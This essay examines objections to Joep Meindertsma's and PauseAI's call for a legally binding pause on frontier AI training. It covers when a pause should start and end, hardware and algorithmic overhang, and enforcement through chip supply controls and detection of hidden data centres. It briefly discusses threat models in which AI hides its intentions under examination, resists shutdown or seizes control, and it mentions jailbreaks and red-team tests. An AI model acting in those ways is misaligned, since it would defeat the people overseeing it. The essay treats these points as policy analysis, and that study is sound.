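# Objections to Joep Meindertsma's proposal to pause frontier AI, and his replies

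## What Meindertsma proposes, and the dispute over when a pause should begin and end

Proposals to pause AI development ask governments or companies to stop training new AI systems beyond a certain level of capability while researchers work out how to control them. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They worried that an AI system more capable than people could pursue goals of its own, resist shutdown and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. No leading laboratory paused. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI to campaign for a longer, legally binding pause.

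Meindertsma is a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in political decisions, and in 2024 he was running the software firm Ontola. In *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, an April 2024 Clearer Thinking interview with Spencer Greenberg, he recalled thinking about AI safety for about seven years as an interesting abstraction. He came to feel that a catastrophe could happen in his lifetime only around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he now chairs the board, while Maxime Fournes runs the organisation as chief executive. PauseAI has revised its proposal several times, so a text on its website in 2026 may not reflect Meindertsma's own view.

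### The proposal and the line at GPT-4

Meindertsma set out his proposal in a July 2023 op-ed with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs public debate about extinction risks. They wanted governments to ban training any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by the computation used in training, and would adjust the figure as better methods got more capability from the same computation. The United States and Britain could start at short notice because the leading laboratories were there, and a treaty would follow. Meindertsma told Greenberg that the pause should last "as long as we need", and that models already in use would stay legal.

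PauseAI worked this up into an outline for a treaty. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) called on every UN member state to sign it, and to set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve releases, and also new training runs above a certain size, with one billion parameters as the example. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.) Above a much higher line, states would ban training altogether unless someone could guarantee the model's safety. A general-purpose model crosses that line if it meets any one of these conditions:

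- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

The capability condition is meant to catch small models that turn out to be strong. PauseAI admits in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that such a cap is tricky to enforce, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before it is trained.

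The comparison with GPT-4 is also the most outdated of the conditions. In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) replaced it with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, and kept the other two limits. The new limit is close to the old one, since GPT-4 itself scored about 86%. By late 2026 companies had released several generations of models well beyond that level, and anyone could download free models that matched it.

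So a pause at the GPT-4 line would no longer freeze the frontier where it stands. Under the rule as Meindertsma describes it, existing models would stay in service, but nobody could train a new one stronger than a model from early 2023 without first guaranteeing its safety. The ban would also apply to a company that wanted to replace a flawed current model with a better-behaved one of equal ability. Because the GPT-4 line was at the frontier in 2023 and is now behind it, the demand has become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

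PauseAI's present leaders rely less on the number. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes simply demand a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, backed by a binding treaty. They call the pause an instrument and would support a better one if it emerged.

### Whether a pause now would come too early

Greenberg put the most common version of this objection to Meindertsma, which is that today's systems have obvious limitations and have caused no massive disaster, so the dangerous kind cannot be very close. Meindertsma partly agreed, saying that AI is valuable and that it is possible to pause too soon. His organisation, PauseAI, does not treat existing models as an existential threat, and its *FAQ* adds that most of the next ones probably won't be either.

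Meindertsma disputed how much certainty to wait for before pausing. Since GPT-3 and GPT-4, researchers had come to expect superhuman AI much sooner, so someone has to decide whether to stop at the median forecast, at the earliest tenth of forecasts, or as soon as the chance of a dangerous AI reaches 1%. Meindertsma thought the chance that the next training run would produce one had already passed 1%, so it was time to stop.

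The figure is Meindertsma's own judgement, with no calculation behind it. It refers to the creation of a system capable of causing a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim and easier to believe than a claim about the catastrophe itself. The 1% in his op-ed with Barten refers to the catastrophe. They quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, who had met nobody in an AI laboratory who put the risk of a next-generation model "blowing up the planet" below 1%.

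Even a 1% chance that a training run produces a dangerous system matters a great deal. If only one such system in ten led to extinction, a single training run would carry a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, an expected loss of about eight million lives. The world's survival since April 2024 is only weak evidence against Meindertsma's claim, because if twenty training runs each had an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous system, all twenty would turn out harmless about 82% of the time. But hardly any record short of disaster could count against such a claim, so it is a poor guide to when to pause.

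PauseAI also has difficulty justifying a particular start date. It accepts that one must weigh the risks against the downsides of pausing, but then relies on a maxim it credits to Stuart Russell: when a deadline is uncertain, do what would be best if the deadline were the shortest one. Taken alone, that maxim would have justified a halt at GPT-3 or earlier. Choosing a date also requires an estimate of the downsides of delay, which PauseAI does not give.

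A more moderate policy would let companies train new models, test them before release and stop when the tests find something alarming. Meindertsma called such testing good but insufficient. A dangerous model already exists on a company's servers by the time it is tested. Its weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run it) can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did, and something can go wrong inside the laboratory. Tests also miss capabilities, and developers later add tools and memory that give a model abilities it lacked during testing.

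Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, objects to early pausing for a different reason. He takes extinction risk seriously, and in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he supported the May 2023 statement ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. But he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause.

He judges when to pause by when extra time would be most useful. He expects technological change to speed up enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI. Around then, systems might also become able to seize control or undermine nuclear deterrence. At that stage, having six months for safety work instead of two, or two years instead of two months, could make an enormous difference. Political will would also be stronger because the evidence would be in plain view. A pause today would provide the same amount of time when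 it is less useful, and it may use up the opportunity to pause again later, especially if it is voluntary.

Shulman also worried that if only the more concerned companies or countries paused, the less concerned would gain on them, and the leader in a close race would have no room to slow down at the critical moment. He would put an early pause far down his list of requests to policymakers, below alignment work (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and government supervision of the companies, because a pause would use up a lot of political capital for a doubtful gain.

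The strategic worry concerns a pause by only some parties, whereas Meindertsma wants a treaty. Shulman said he might take a different view of a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. Shulman's best case is an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research.

The argument that an early pause would use up the opportunity works well against a six-month pause, which would expire long before the period Shulman cares about. It works less well against an open-ended pause, because the critical period would not arrive while the pause held. The objection therefore also assumes that an early open-ended pause would collapse, perhaps because years passed without visible danger and governments lost patience. I find that plausible because states that sign before the evidence is clear have less reason to keep to the agreement, which is close to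 Shulman's own point about political momentum. But he offered no historical case of one pause making a later one harder to achieve.

On timing, PauseAI argues that getting from protests and lobbying to a treaty in force could take many years, so a campaign that waits for proof of danger will finish too late. Waiting also lets more people conclude that a pause is impossible, and brings more money into lobbying against one. Meindertsma did not make this argument in the 2024 interview.

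The slowness of treaties is a good reason to start campaigning early, but a weaker reason to start pausing early. Governments could negotiate a treaty now that takes effect at some later danger sign, and Shulman's argument is no objection to that. PauseAI's current strategy is close to this position. Da Rui and Fournes think a triggering event will almost certainly be needed to overcome the inertia, and that the movement's job is to be ready before it happens.

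### Whether a pause would ever end

Meindertsma would let development resume once developers can build "provably safe" AI. He told Greenberg this meant a mathematical guarantee, available before release or even before training, that a system will not go rogue or help to make biological or cyber weapons. Greenberg asked how this could work for a system that finds faults in computer code. A programmer could use such a system to check her own software, but a criminal could use it to attack someone else's, and the AI cannot determine whose code it is reading.

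Meindertsma conceded almost the whole point. He said he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and added, "I don't even know exactly how to define it". He argued instead that current systems are provably *unsafe*, because users have managed to "jailbreak" virtually every language model by finding prompts that make it break its own rules. One counterexample does refute a guarantee, but getting a model to make a racist remark against its instructions doesn't show that it can cause a catastrophe. Greenberg pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, because someone could use it as a club. Meindertsma did not know whether it would be enough for a system to be unable to escape human control, but he thought mathematicians and safety experts could work out a standard. He also wanted prior agreement on who would own and control such an AI.

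Greenberg then spoke as an imaginary company founder, who would be left in limbo with no idea how to get out. Meindertsma conceded that the proposal was "a bit vague", but argued that a pause is reversible, because democratic societies can decide to resume development, while superhuman intelligence can't be reversed once it exists. He therefore thought it made sense to risk pausing by mistake, even without knowing exactly when the pause should end.

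This is his best argument, and it depends on the pause being reversible in practice as well as in law. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, had given reasons to doubt that it would be in a September 2023 debate on AI pauses. Many people who fear AI worry that it will hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, Barnett argued, no available method could strictly prove a new system safe, and without an incredible breakthrough in understanding how AI works internally, such proof might be impossible for decades, perhaps centuries. Governments would then extend a temporary pause by default. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, would help sustain it, and everyone would be more hesitant to lift it because capabilities might jump suddenly when it ended.

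Barnett cited precedents for both temporary and lasting pauses. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. He put the chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end, at between 10% and 50%.

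These cases show that temporary bans can last, but not that lifting them was impossible or that keeping them was a mistake. Few people want to resume atmospheric nuclear testing, for example. Barnett's stronger point is that if advanced AI would speed up cures for disease and ageing, a long pause would leave some people to die before those cures arrive. That loss is also irreversible, though far smaller than extinction, and how much it should count depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. Barnett found the case for catastrophe abstract and thin on evidence from real systems, while Meindertsma considers the risk "insanely high".

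PauseAI responds to the fear of an endless pause by saying that the conditions for resuming development should be stated clearly, and its own condition is that building provably safe AI becomes possible. This does not answer Barnett, whose whole complaint was that the condition could not be met, and PauseAI's founder has said that he can neither define the condition nor be sure that anyone can meet it. PauseAI accepts that a pause on the largest general models could therefore become a permanent ban. It wrote in its 2024 proposal that alignment may be unsolvable, and that in that case the world should never allow such systems to be trained.

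Barnett's argument would not apply to a softer condition, and Meindertsma has used one. In the 2023 op-ed, development could continue once regulators were convinced that a particular model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Regulators could be convinced without a mathematical proof. But the same op-ed required researchers to "decisively" solve alignment before anyone went past the danger line, and society to address how to combine humanity's conflicting values, along with "many more" problems. PauseAI has since added a political condition. The April 2026 version of its proposal would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, for example because they objected to the values its makers had given it (PauseAI, 2026).

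Existing treaties are of little use as models for ending a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke also observes that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as intractable, and instead considers exit conditions based on existing practice. One is resistance to attack. A developer pays testers to try to make a model produce harmful output, and passes if they fail. In one such trial, testers worked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

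Finke is more favourable to Meindertsma's suggestion of leaving the standard to experts, but adds a deadline. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new international organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If governments cannot agree on those conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Governments would make the final decision because they may weigh the risks differently from any expert council, and might refuse to join if such a council could bind them.

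This would give Greenberg's founder an end date, but developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race. If nobody can agree by then that AI is safe, governments would have to choose between extending and ending the limits under Finke's plan, whereas Meindertsma's pause would continue.

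## The objection that a pause stores up a sudden jump in capability

During a pause, chip makers would keep improving their products even though AI companies could not train larger models on them. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, based an objection on this in the same September 2023 debate as Barnett. She wrote that most pause proposals, including PauseAI's, restricted the training of models but not hardware research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause (four doublings) and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause (eight doublings).

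If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could put the whole gain, called a hardware overhang, into their next models. Belrose feared this would cause a fast takeoff, a jump in capability too quick for people to notice and correct faults. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, engineers can fix what went wrong and use well-tested models to help check the new one. After a large jump, they may get only one attempt. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she thought the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than if there had been no pause. She also expected governments to end the pause hastily, because the date would become a political fight and rival countries would be catching up.

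A sixteenfold gain would not be unusual. One reader, commenting on the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, estimated that the largest training runs had historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate they grow sixteenfold in about two and a half years, and developers went through several such periods without a fast takeoff. The danger would have to come from compressing those two and a half years into a few months. Belrose herself thought a fast takeoff unlikely without a pause, partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would also soften the jump after a pause.

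### PauseAI's replies

PauseAI quotes Belrose's calculation on its website and calls it a serious concern. It replies that it would also pause "relevant compute improvements" and that there are strong arguments against an overhang occurring. It adds that nobody should resume development, on new or old hardware, before knowing how to build safe AI.

Pausing hardware would address Belrose's complaint, but she considered it much harder politically than pausing training, because the same kinds of chip are used in consumer electronics and scientific research. Another commenter on the essay about overhang risk preferred to target advanced chip factories, because the time lost when a large factory opens five years late is harder to make up than lost time in software. Freezing chip designs would not be enough. Factories could keep producing the current ones, and after ten years there would be far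 more chips to train on. To prevent an overhang, a hardware pause would also have to limit how many AI chips companies make or accumulate, but PauseAI's reply covers only hardware improvements.

Waiting until AI is safe removes the danger only if the pause lasts that long. If it collapsed after ten years because a new government withdrew or the public lost patience, developers would have better hardware but still lack a method for making AI safe, which is Belrose's scenario. Her objection concerns what governments are likely to do, so PauseAI can't answer it by saying what should happen at the end of a pause.

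Belrose's sudden jump and Barnett's endless pause cannot both happen, because the jump would come when the pause ended and the accumulated gains were released at once. If restrictions tend to outlast their purpose, as Barnett argued, that may never happen. A critic can still consider both outcomes possible and bad, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other becomes.

### Whether overhangs happen in other technologies

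The reply that an overhang may not occur at all can be tested against history. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries. It looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend while an important input kept improving, and rapid growth then brought the technology back to the old trend.

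It found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the war diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the pre-war trend before another standstill. The record also had little economic value, so few people were trying to break it. If it had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner, and speeds would have risen more smoothly.

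The capacity of optical cables shows the expected pause and rapid return to trend much more clearly, but the cause was technical: one generation of cable needed three simultaneous design changes, where most had needed one. American Prohibition is closer to an AI pause, since the government banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933, while industry in general improved. AI Impacts found no usable figures on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, its author acknowledged that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, though not to the other great powers' navies.

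AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the shortage of examples. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. Strict guidelines replaced the recombinant DNA moratorium that Barnett cited, for instance, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the moratorium. A ban also drives away investors and students, and the students are slower to come back. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chip makers have less reason to improve them.

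The last of these reasons is weaker for the pause Meindertsma proposes than for a ban on AI altogether. He would leave existing models in service, so companies would still need chips to run them, and probably more as they found new uses. One commenter on the essay about overhang risk estimated that a pause confined to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a more basic objection to the comparison. In many technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, but in AI it may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

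The study therefore suggests that a full catch-up after a pause is generally unlikely, but few of its cases resemble AI in this respect. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible and bad, but does not expect one by default.

### Better methods under a fixed limit

Efficiency gains would accumulate during a pause as well as hardware. Researchers also find ways to get the same capability from less computation, and they could keep doing so even if every chip factory closed. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles each year. After five years it would be 2^5 = 32 times higher, so a training run just under PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP could achieve what would have taken about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

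One recent estimate is close to that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or roughly 1.9 a year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the old efficiency. But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of PauseAI's limit, and they did not have access to the companies' private methods.

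The pace may be much faster inside the companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. Five years of such gains would make a permitted run equivalent to one of 10^30 FLOP. Davidson also explains why such figures could overstate progress under a cap. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain exists only because companies have kept increasing the size of their runs. He guesses that the correction for this is small. He is writing about AI that automates its own improvement and does not mention a pause, but a legal limit would also hold training computation fixed.

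Even over a short pause, the size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed rates. The commenter who cited the growth of training runs calculated that after three years developers could train with 32,000 times as much effective computation, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. Belrose's rate for hardware gives a factor of only 2.3 over three years, and Patel and Han's figures give about 6.6 for methods. With the same eightfold growth in budgets, the total is about 120, which is still a large jump but hundreds of times smaller than the commenter's.

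Unlike gains from better hardware, much of the gain from better methods would arrive during the pause, as permitted models grew stronger each year under a fixed limit on computation. That would leave a smaller jump at the end, but the pause would also limit capability less each year. Meindertsma and Barten anticipated this in their op-ed when they asked regulators to adjust the limit for better methods. If methods improved by 1.9 times a year, regulators would have to lower the limit from 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^23 within five years to hold capability steady. Many more companies and universities could afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have more to monitor.

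A model can also improve without any new training. Belrose pointed out that language models do better when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that better hardware makes this cheaper. Such methods have become a large part of progress since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time companies used more computation to run models, did more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and introduced models that reason at length before answering. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of the paper's four measures, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

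Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But o3 scored higher on an index of capability, 149 to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. PauseAI's limit would cover such gains if regulators counted reinforcement learning as training, but it would not cover computation that users run on a finished model.

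PauseAI replies that its condition on expected capabilities is meant to cover small but dangerous models, and that it also supports a pause on "relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements". It admits that such a pause would be harder to enforce than limits on computation, because software is harder to trace than hardware. A better training method can fit in a short document, and existing models, which Meindertsma would keep legal, could help to find one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast.

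### OpenAI's stall and recovery

Something like an overhang may already have happened at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its models' loss after pretraining, which measures their error in predicting unseen text. Cotra and Denain analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

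A fall in loss can come from larger training runs, better data or better methods, so this is not a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests an explanation that needs no sudden change in the pace of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. It also exploited a "compute overhang", the larger computing capacity it had not yet been able to use. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to improve on it.

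If gw is right, stored-up progress in AI can arrive within months. The cause of OpenAI's stall was technical, so the case resembles the optical cables more than a legal ban. The jump in pretraining also brought no matching jump in two broad indices of capability, according to a METR research note that Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which can raise scores while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and to training after pretraining. So the company kept advancing by other routes during its stall, and a pause that closed those routes too would leave more progress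 to catch up on.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Belrose had a second reason to oppose a pause, which would apply even if no overhang built up. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they need to test it and fix what fails. A pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She regarded the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, since researchers then had no general AI system to study and worked mostly on theory. In her view, that work achieved very little and left behind some misleading ideas. The useful methods came later, from work on real language models. One of them, training models on people's ratings of their answers, also made the models more useful, and she concluded that safety and capability research are almost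 inseparable. If so, PauseAI's pause on better algorithms would stop some safety work too.

The history is suggestive, but it compares having no capable models with having some. It does not show that researchers run out of things to learn from the models they have. A pause today would also leave them with models several generations stronger than GPT-4, since Meindertsma would keep existing models legal. They would, however, lose the chance to train new models at that level and see whether a different method makes them safer.

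PauseAI proposes to approve certain training runs for this purpose if someone can assure their safety. That helps with experiments that are plainly harmless. For the models researchers most need to understand, the condition is nearly circular, because they would have to assure a model's safety before doing the research meant to show them how. A looser exception could allow stronger models inside a secure laboratory, but Meindertsma himself warns that a dangerous model can leak or do harm before anyone releases it. If too few runs qualify, PauseAI's fallback is to try to raise human intelligence with other technologies.

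A post promoting PauseAI's October 2023 protests, *The International PauseAI Protest*, is more open to the objection, listing the dangers of hardware overhang and the value of advanced models for safety research among the unsettled questions. A pause may be worth the risk of an overhang if alignment research mainly needs time and AI that matches people in every area is close. But if the research depends on having advanced AI, an overhang could shorten the period in which researchers would learn most.

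How much time researchers would lose in the second case depends on how quickly developers caught up. The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that many people who hold this view already expect the last stage before superhuman AI to take only a couple of years. Researchers would lose much of that period only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The essay calls this unlikely because developers would need to rebuild teams and supporting infrastructure as well as buy chips. They would have less to rebuild if those teams kept working on permitted models during the pause.

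Using each new chip as soon as it exists does not reliably prevent a jump either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how a jump could happen without a pause. Once a company finishes training a very capable model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it.

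## The objection that less careful developers would carry on, and the problem of enforcement

Greenberg objected in the Clearer Thinking interview that if the law requires a pause, the worst actors will be the ones who ignore it, and they may catch up with or overtake the responsible ones. They could be companies that break the law, countries that care less about safety, or rogue groups. A government can police companies on its own territory, but it has to persuade or coerce a rival country, and it can do nothing about a secret project until somebody finds it.

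China is the rival that critics usually have in mind. Finke cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would catch up in about seven months and then lead. Catching up might take longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, since there would be no new ones to copy.

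Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a defensive version of the argument in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. He thought the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against other people's AI. A company that paused might have to protect its customers from attackers with better models than its own. Pachocki added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

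### What a partial pause might do

Belrose expected any pause that governments actually adopted to be partial. Each country could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret, and she doubted that every government would come to see alignment as so difficult. If the United States and some of its allies paused without the rest, she predicted several effects:

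- illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would train models on rented computers abroad;
- the researchers least concerned about safety would join companies in other countries, and with remote work they might not even need to move;
- governments outside the pause would promote AI investment to get ahead while they could;
- legal laboratories would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example with models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them better.

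Enforcement would also become harder each year as hardware got cheaper and smaller. She thought countries that paused might be tempted to go to war to stop the others.

David Manheim, who had written another essay for the same debate, called this a straw man. He wanted governments to begin by monitoring computing power, enforcing existing laws against AI developers and committing to an international regime that would limit dangerous models. Belrose answered that this preparation made no difference, because if too few countries joined, governments would still have to pause with an inadequate coalition or not pause at all.

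Manheim's defence is not fully available to Meindertsma, whose op-ed did propose that two countries go first.

### Meindertsma's reply: control the chips

Meindertsma granted Greenberg's point, calling it "definitely a risk", and said he would expect people to continue if governments paused carelessly. He thought telling companies to stop or pay a fine would not be enough. Governments had to make it physically hard to train a dangerous model, and he believed they could, because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Nvidia sold nearly all the chips used for training, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with equipment that he said came from ASML, a Dutch company. Governments could keep powerful hardware away from rogue developers by tracking sales and restricting who could buy, an approach called compute governance.

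The AI chip supply chain is still narrow, though not quite as he described it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia matters less than Meindertsma suggested, because a government that controls the factories can control the chips made there, whether Nvidia, Google or another company designed them. Enforcement is harder in a country that has its own chip factories, such as China.

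PauseAI would rely on a treaty as well as on chips. It describes national pauses as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing development, whatever the others do. The treaty would change those incentives and punish countries that break it. PauseAI says economic sanctions may be enough, but "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". It argues that secret projects could not hide large clusters, because they use too much power and their buildings are too distinctive. It expects non-state groups to need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to gather the resources for human-level AI, and argues that a ban would also remove the commercial reason to try.

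PauseAI gives several reasons why China might agree to a treaty. China regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country, and a controlling government has more to fear from a technology it can't control. China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. China would have to sign the treaty too, and PauseAI expects it to want one that reliably stopped everyone else.

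Only the last of these arguments is strong. Strict rules on what chatbots may tell the public show that the Chinese government will interfere with its companies, but not that it will give up a strategic technology. One diplomatic remark doesn't commit China to anything. Because China is behind, it would gain something valuable from a treaty that also held back the United States, but for the same reason it would be harder to persuade Washington to accept one.

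Military force is a poor way to enforce a pause in China. A government could conceivably strike a data centre in a small state, but hardly any would risk nuclear war by striking one in China, and the Chinese government knows that. A treaty between the two leading AI powers would last only if both preferred it to a race.

### Whether one or two countries should pause first

Meindertsma and PauseAI have been inconsistent about who should pause first. In their 2023 op-ed, Barten and Meindertsma proposed that the United States and Britain pause first, followed by a treaty that included China. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI likewise says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, but warns that nobody can expect them to risk their competitive advantage for long. Yet PauseAI also lists a national pause among the political compromises that could be worse than no pause, because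 it might let a worse actor reach human-level AI first.

These positions are compatible if the national pause is short and a treaty follows quickly. With a lead of seven months, the United States could stop for a few months and still be level or ahead when it resumed. But PauseAI says a treaty could take many years, and a pause that long would last far longer than the lead. A national law that took effect only when other named countries passed the same law would avoid the problem. Neither Meindertsma's op-ed nor PauseAI's proposal includes such a condition.

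### What chip controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a trial of Meindertsma's idea, although the United States aims to keep its lead rather than to stop everyone.

US export controls on AI chips have had large gaps. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, responded in May 2026 with guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, wherever they bought the chips (BIS 2026).

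A company can also use a chip without owning it. Meindertsma spoke of stopping rogue actors from "getting their hands on" hardware, but Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. This is Belrose's offshore computing, although the customers were evading an export control rather than a pause. The US government acted against this on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia,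 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance". One Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add together the totals for linked data centres that work as one.

The United States began restricting remote access to chips four years after its first chip controls. A pause with a loophole that large could fail long before anyone closed it.

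Political will has been as much of a problem as technical difficulty. In January 2026 the American government relaxed its policy on exporting some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* sets out the conditions. Ten months later it tightened the rules on renting chips. A pause enforced through chips would depend on governments keeping such controls in place for years, against the wishes of companies that want to sell.

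### Finding a hidden training run

Meindertsma and Barten had argued in their op-ed that enforcement was realistic because only large companies and data centres could train leading models. Koopmanschap and Barten later examined how far enforcement could go in practice. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping new chips from being diverted, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden.

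Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to monitor the declared chips. Cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work would show what the chips were doing, and if doubts remained, inspectors could switch off the building. New chips are also manageable as long as so few factories can make them. Hidden chips are the weak point. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

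Satellites can find the largest sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

How much this matters depends on what a hidden site could train. The times below are rough estimates that assume an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that rate.

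| Hidden H100s or equivalent | How visible the site is, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 3 days | 10 months |
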